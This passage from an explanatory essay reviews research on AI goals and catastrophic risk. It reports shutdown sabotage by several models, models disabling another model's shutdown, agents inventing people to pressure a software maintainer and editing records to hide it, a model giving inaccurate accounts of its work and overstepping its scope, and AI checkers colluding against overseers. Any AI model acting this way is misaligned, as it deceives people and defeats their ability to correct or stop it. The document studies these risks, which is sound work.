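Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a much plainer setting. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, AI models worked on a series of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

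Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, because a model that shut down at once could not finish the problems the same user had asked it to solve. The researchers built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
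| The user says in advance that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The user adds that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one after someone wipes it | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

This was a strict measure, since a model that only looked at its files before shutting down counted as not complying. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over at least 500 runs each.

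The last version is the most informative because it kept the shutdown and removed only the conflict with the task. A strong drive to keep running should have produced some resistance even without that conflict. Excessive pursuit of the task explains all the results in the table. A weak drive is still possible, since a model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of complying 1,000 times in a row. The models may also have recognised that nothing was at stake. Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, including in 89% of the cases where it failed to comply after a warning.

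Another reason for caution is that a model might care about preserving its character rather than a single instance. Such a model would have no reason to resist the ordinary shutdown in this test, though it might object to the version in which it would be replaced.

Palisade's later experiments were less reassuring. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models in more than 100,000 runs and found that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when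 prompted*.

Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer instructions and found that they worked less well than its own, which supports its view that behaviour in this test depends heavily on wording. But ambiguity is a poor explanation for Grok 4's behaviour, because the instruction said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4 with a shutdown after the task, so Grok 4's result doesn't rule out any of the three explanations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance.

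A reader of Google DeepMind's reply objected that clear instructions can outweigh a motive without removing it. The reader argued that the models had correctly reasoned that staying switched on would help with their task, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. People can't write an instruction against every harmful step it might suggest, the reader added. One of the researchers answered that a reason to stay on until a particular task is done differs from a general tendency toward self-preservation. The reader saw no difference in kind, because a system only has to notice that staying on helps with many tasks.

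The researcher is right about what the experiment shows, since the models' reason to resist ended with the task. But the reader's concern doesn't depend on a lasting goal, because a system working on a task that takes weeks has the same reason to resist until the task is done.

### Protecting another AI model

A 2026 experiment is harder to explain as excessive pursuit of a task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which models could save another AI model from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model.

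Fortune also reports a Google DeepMind finding that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Song, one of the researchers on the project, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. If so, an instruction to complete a task at any cost doesn't explain why the models protected another AI. A lasting preference for keeping AI models running would explain the result, but so would imitation of human writing, which contains many examples of people standing by a friend. Changing the history between the two models while keeping the stakes the same would help to separate these explanations, because a general preference for preserving AI models should extend to strangers and rivals.

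### How long an assigned goal lasts

An AI system with a lasting goal must keep pursuing it despite distractions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well AI models keep to an assigned goal by having them manage a simulated investment fund. Each model's instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails that encouraged the other goal but did not order it to switch.

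The researchers measured goal drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = (share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure) − (share with pressure).

If an agent invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Across four models, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those with the emissions goal. Stating that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly.

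Agents drifted in both directions, so a single built-in preference for profits or for the climate can't explain all of the drift. Such a preference might explain why agents with the profit goal drifted further, but so might the differences between the messages that pushed agents in each direction.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly after 64 rounds of trading for profit, whereas GPT-4o mini had drifted substantially after 16. To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents drift more because they repeat patterns in their context than because the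 original instruction is far back in it. But most of the correlations behind this conclusion weren't statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original kind of pressure, they showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. This is some support for Soares's claim that models will show more wanting as they get better at long tasks, at least for goals that people assign.

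The newer models were more likely to drift when they took over from a weaker one, a kind of handover that is common in real systems. After reading a record of 30 rounds in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, several of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted in every version of the experiment.

Menon and colleagues also reversed an agent's goal by rewriting its system prompt partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits when they should have switched to reducing emissions. The researchers had assigned the profit goal, and the record of the agent's earlier actions was enough to sustain it, but someone who saw only the later rounds could mistake this for a lasting desire for profit. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually made the switch.

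These experiments show that the context alone can keep a model pursuing an assigned goal after the assignment ends. They don't rule out lasting goals in the weights, because both teams studied only goals that came from a prompt.

### Steady preferences and scattered mistakes

Another approach is to test whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected models' stated preferences across many scenarios and checked whether a single utility function could account for them. Circular preferences, like the majority votes on the lunar lander, would fail this check. The researchers found that more capable models made more consistent choices, and concluded that coherent value systems were emerging in them.

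Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether a model fails in the same way each time it attempts a task. They divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes follow no pattern.

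For example, suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 12 and then 16. Its average is 14, so its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 4, which is 20% of the total error of 20. A better model answers 8 and then 14. Its average is 11, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 9, which is 90% of the total error of 10. The second model's total error is half as large, but its errors are much less consistent.

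Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. Difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

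Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest ones, though the data on the hardest questions were somewhat noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

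The two findings are compatible, because an AI model could rank outcomes consistently when answering short questions and still fail unpredictably during long tasks. The disagreement is about what to expect from future systems. That depends on whether stated preferences guide behaviour during long tasks, which neither measure shows.

Consistent preferences are also compatible with all three explanations. Training could have put lasting goals in the weights, but a model that always imitates the same character would give consistent answers too. And as Shah showed, a system can be coherent without having goals about the world.

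*The Hot Mess of AI* provides evidence against strong, stable wrong goals in the tasks it covers. But those tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues thought the scoring rewarded what people wanted. They worried that if training rewarded the wrong thing, bias, meaning consistent error, would come to dominate as models improved. Some failures are already consistent. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario, although researchers had refined the scenario to produce that behavior.

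### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Experiments with fictional executives do not show whether models would treat real people the same way. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, disclosed that some models had done so. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. The target was a simulated network, but the agents had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations.

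The most serious actions came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to.

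Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none. These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used.

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete their assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, which gave it a reason to look outside that scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the information they needed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because that instruction hadn't seemed necessary before.

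Random error can't explain a deception that continued over many steps. Excessive pursuit of the task explains it well, along with much of the attack on Hugging Face that same month, and doesn't require a lasting goal. The agents could still have been imitating hackers, since the exercise gave them that role and deceiving people is a familiar part of it. AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A useful test would be to repeat the exercise in a realistic but closed setting and cancel the task partway through. An agent that was only pursuing the task should then stop pressing the maintainer.

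### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking back.

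In a possibly related improvement, the model was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. We would expect this if training a model to persist also made it more likely to persist past limits that people wanted to keep, as Yudkowsky and Soares predicted.

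However, overstepping doesn't have to increase with every new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the predecessor stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model.

The press accounts give no rates or test designs for GPT-6.1 Astra, so we can't rule out any of the three explanations from this case. Excessive pursuit of tasks is the simplest explanation, and it may also cover the inaccurate reports, because a system that learns from ratings of its work can get higher ratings by making the work sound complete. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. Even if the training works, it won't reveal the cause by itself, since it could suppress the habit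 whether the model had imitated it or learned it from earlier rewards.

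## What each view implies for catastrophic risk

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe vary in how much they depend on the agent view, from heavily to not at all. The best-known argument, that AI systems could take power from people and keep it, relies on some of the five properties much more than others.

### The takeover argument in four steps

Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the philosophical case for catastrophic risk and set it out as answers to four questions:

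- Why would AI systems seek power? Because of instrumental convergence: money, computers and survival help with most goals.
- Why would they get it? They might become far better than people at tasks such as trading shares or designing weapons. They might also become very numerous, since copying software is cheap, and cooperate. Or people might hand them power, as an army would by giving them control of its drones.
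- Why would this be catastrophic? The systems would compete with people for resources, and could gain by making people unable to interfere.
- Why would anyone build them? Some people would dismiss the danger, competition would leave little time for safety, and a dangerous system might appear safe until its release.

Bales and colleagues don't sort these steps by property, so the table is an inference from their argument.

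| Step | Needs | Is stronger with | Can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seek power | World-directed goals | Continuous existence | Individuality, learning in use, self-modification |
| They get it | None of the five | Individuality, learning in use, self-modification, continuous existence | World-directed goals, if people hand over the power |
| They use it in ways that do lasting harm | World-directed goals that conflict with people's | Individuality, continuous existence | Learning in use, self-modification |
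| People build and release them anyway | None of the five | Learning in use, self-modification, world-directed goals | Individuality, continuous existence |

Learning in use and self-modification strengthen the last step because the deployed version is no longer the one developers tested. World-directed goals also strengthen it because they give a system a reason to behave well during tests.

World-directed goals are the only one of these properties that the takeover argument requires. Evidence that advanced AI consists of many short-lived copies with fixed weights would weaken the argument but not refute it, because the copies could still share a lasting goal. If the copies have no lasting goals, the argument fails at its first step. A system that pursued a bounded task to excess could still do great damage, but it would have no reason to keep power once the task ended.

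Self-modification matters less than early writers assumed. Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib's argument that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling the improved version's goals. Even if he is right, people could produce very capable systems by automating AI research. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen before any AI system sought power, or because one did.

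One objection to the takeover argument is that people design AI systems, and a company that caused a catastrophe would ruin itself. Bales and colleagues answer that developers may not foresee how the systems they train will behave. In one experiment, developers wanted a system to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for points, and it steered in circles to collect them. In another, a system that had learned to gather apples and pick up shields against monsters kept collecting shields where there were no monsters. This is a small example of a habit outlasting its purpose, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI drives to do. But neither system sought power, and the developers easily noticed both faults.

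### What "loss of control" assumes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research for policymakers, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems must be capable of undermining control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity.

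This definition doesn't require learning in use or individuality, since several systems could be involved. Self-modification appears only as the ability to create variants of oneself, one item in a longer list of relevant capabilities. Continuous existence matters much more, because the systems would have to carry out long plans and keep operating while people tried to shut them down, though a succession of copies could do this. The systems would usually have a goal that conflicts with what people intend, but the report also includes cases where a person deliberately directs a system to undermine control. The definition is therefore closest to the agent view on goals and persistence.

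Its assessment of present systems is from February 2026 and is now partly out of date. It concluded that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and had shown the relevant behaviours mainly in laboratories, where they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Since then, the time horizons METR measures for agents have lengthened, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. Neither development shows that AI systems could prevent people from regaining control, which is the hardest part of the definition to meet.

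A footnote limits the discussion to "active" loss of control, excluding the passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that if AI is disruptive enough, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Many of the dangers that would remain under the services view are of this kind.

### Dangers in a world of services

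Drexler devoted a chapter of his 2019 report to the risks of AI services, which he never claimed would be inherently safe. The first risk he lists is that services could build the dangerous agents that the agent view predicts. A customer could order a general, self-modifying agent with an open-ended goal, and building one would by then be easier than it is now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists deliberately releasing highly agentic systems among the ways people could lose control.

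Drexler's example of a dangerous goal is to maximise the flow of money into certain bank accounts. Suppose a system with this goal has bet that a company's shares will fall, and can use the internet, including other AI services. It could profit by spreading false news or crashing a power grid. The other services might each do an ordinary job, such as writing an article or testing a network for weaknesses, without information about the purpose.

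People could also misuse services directly. Drexler expected AI to help with defence as well as attack, but he didn't claim that defence would win. Whether it would probably depends on the kind of attack. A service that finds flaws in software is much more useful to a defender who can repair them within a day than to one who needs a year.

Services that harm the people who want them are harder to deal with. Drexler mentioned games that AI makes more addictive and messages that developers optimise for appeal, whether or not they are true. More capable systems would do both better. Bounding a system's goals would not prevent the harm, because "keep this person watching tonight" is a bounded task. Giving users more control would not help either, since they would choose the service again. Drexler thought such services might raise problems of values and policy that have no solution.

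### Growth that nobody intends

Even if no AI system wants power, an economy of AI services could behave somewhat as though it did. Drexler called such tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light without planning to. He found an ordinary cause for each of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list.

| Instrumental goal | What produces it in a world of services |
|---|---|
| Survival | Owners keep software that is useful and doesn't disrupt its own operation |
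| Keeping goals unchanged | Security services protect other software from tampering, but allow authorised updates |
| Greater intelligence | Research services improve AI, one bounded task at a time |
| Better technology | Companies compete to improve hardware and software |
| More resources | Services earn money by being useful, or take it by theft or fraud |

To see how strong such a tendency could become, suppose that 10% of services, by size, belong to owners who reinvest nearly everything in more computers, so these services grow by 20% a year while the other 90% grow by 5%. The fast-growing services make up about 30% of the total after ten years and about 62% after twenty. The economy has shifted towards acquiring computers, even though each service did only what its customers asked.

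Drexler warned against treating this as the will of a single agent. A market can't plan to deceive regulators who threaten its growth, as an AI system that resists correction might, so people can change its direction with a tax or a law. But markets contain companies that can plan and lobby, and AI services would help them do both. Drexler also thought that coupled services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour, and wanted researchers to study when this would happen.

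He later argued that AI models lack a drive to survive because developers select them for usefulness. The same reasoning is less reassuring when applied to companies and their services. Competition selects them partly for growth, so we should expect those that grow to become more common.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this kind of competition could end in catastrophe. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike. The other reason is that these systems need people to function, and AI could remove that need.

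In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want largely because people earn wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, wages will shrink as a share of the economy, and production will depend less on what people want. States also need their citizens, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and an automated police force won't refuse an order to break up a peaceful protest. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it. That limit disappears if AI systems can spread the ideology instead.

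People might try to use one system to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would replace the lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence the state's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to reinforce one another, because anyone who refuses to replace people with AI will lose ground to those who make the switch.

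At first, people might become richer while losing influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live. This could happen without any of the five properties, even if every AI system were a bounded service that did exactly what its owner asked. Better services would speed the process up.

The argument is a forecast, and the evidence for it is indirect. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite a great deal of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to others, whereas AI could do the new tasks as well. They also point to states that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This supports the direction of the argument more than its extreme conclusion, because even those states need human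 officials and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so a long pause would also change the forecast.

The main objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI, which does what people want, could increase their real control over events. It adds that people can respond to gradual problems as they appear, whereas a takeover might leave no time. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* thought corrigible AI, which accepts correction, would solve the problem because people who noticed they were losing influence could tell the systems to change course.

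This works if somebody can give the instruction without falling behind a rival. Suppose two rival countries would both prefer to keep people in command of their armies, and each has a perfectly loyal AI adviser. Each adviser may correctly report that its country will fall behind if it keeps people in command and its rival doesn't. Loyal advisers could also help to negotiate and verify a treaty. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether better advice eases agreement faster than it intensifies competition, and nobody has good evidence on that yet. A slow process gives people time to respond, but their votes, wages and strikes give them less influence as it continues.

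### Which precautions make sense under both views

Someone who accepts the agent view will want researchers to find out what goals AI models have before the models become much more capable. Someone who accepts the services view will put more effort into dividing authority, limiting tasks and having separate systems check each other. To make collusion harder, Drexler also recommended checkers that keep no memory from one problem to the next, so that they have little chance to reach an understanding with the systems they check.

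| Measure | If the agent view is right | If the services view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Studying AI models' goals | Essential, because a hidden lasting goal could defeat other safeguards | Useful, because imitation and training on long tasks can still produce unwanted drives |
| Limiting access and permissions | Buys time, but may fail against a much more capable system | A main safeguard against accidents and misuse |
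| Using AI systems to check other AI systems | Risky, because they might cooperate against people | A main safeguard, provided the systems are varied |
| Delaying the most capable systems | Gives researchers time to solve the problem of goals | Also delays services that could help with defence |
| Protecting people's economic and political influence | Does little to stop a takeover | The main response to gradual disempowerment |

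Studying AI systems' goals and limiting their permissions are worthwhile under both views. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the risk of a deployment depends partly on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A coding system that can edit one folder of the online shop can do less harm than one that can also create accounts and rent servers, whether the cause is a lasting goal, a careless instruction or a criminal customer. Monitoring what agents send each other is also useful under both views, because it could reveal either a conspiracy or a mistake spreading from one agent to the next.

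The measures against gradual disempowerment have little to do with the design of AI systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to go into how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI systems can own and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind.

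The views conflict most sharply over using AI to oversee AI. Drexler's approach relies on this, but if Yudkowsky is right that very capable systems would bargain with each other, adding more of them as overseers could give people false confidence. Developers can reduce this risk by using different AI models as checkers and by planting known faults to see whether the checkers report them. Such tests are worth running under either view, but they can't rule out a checker that can tell planted faults from real ones and reports only the planted ones.
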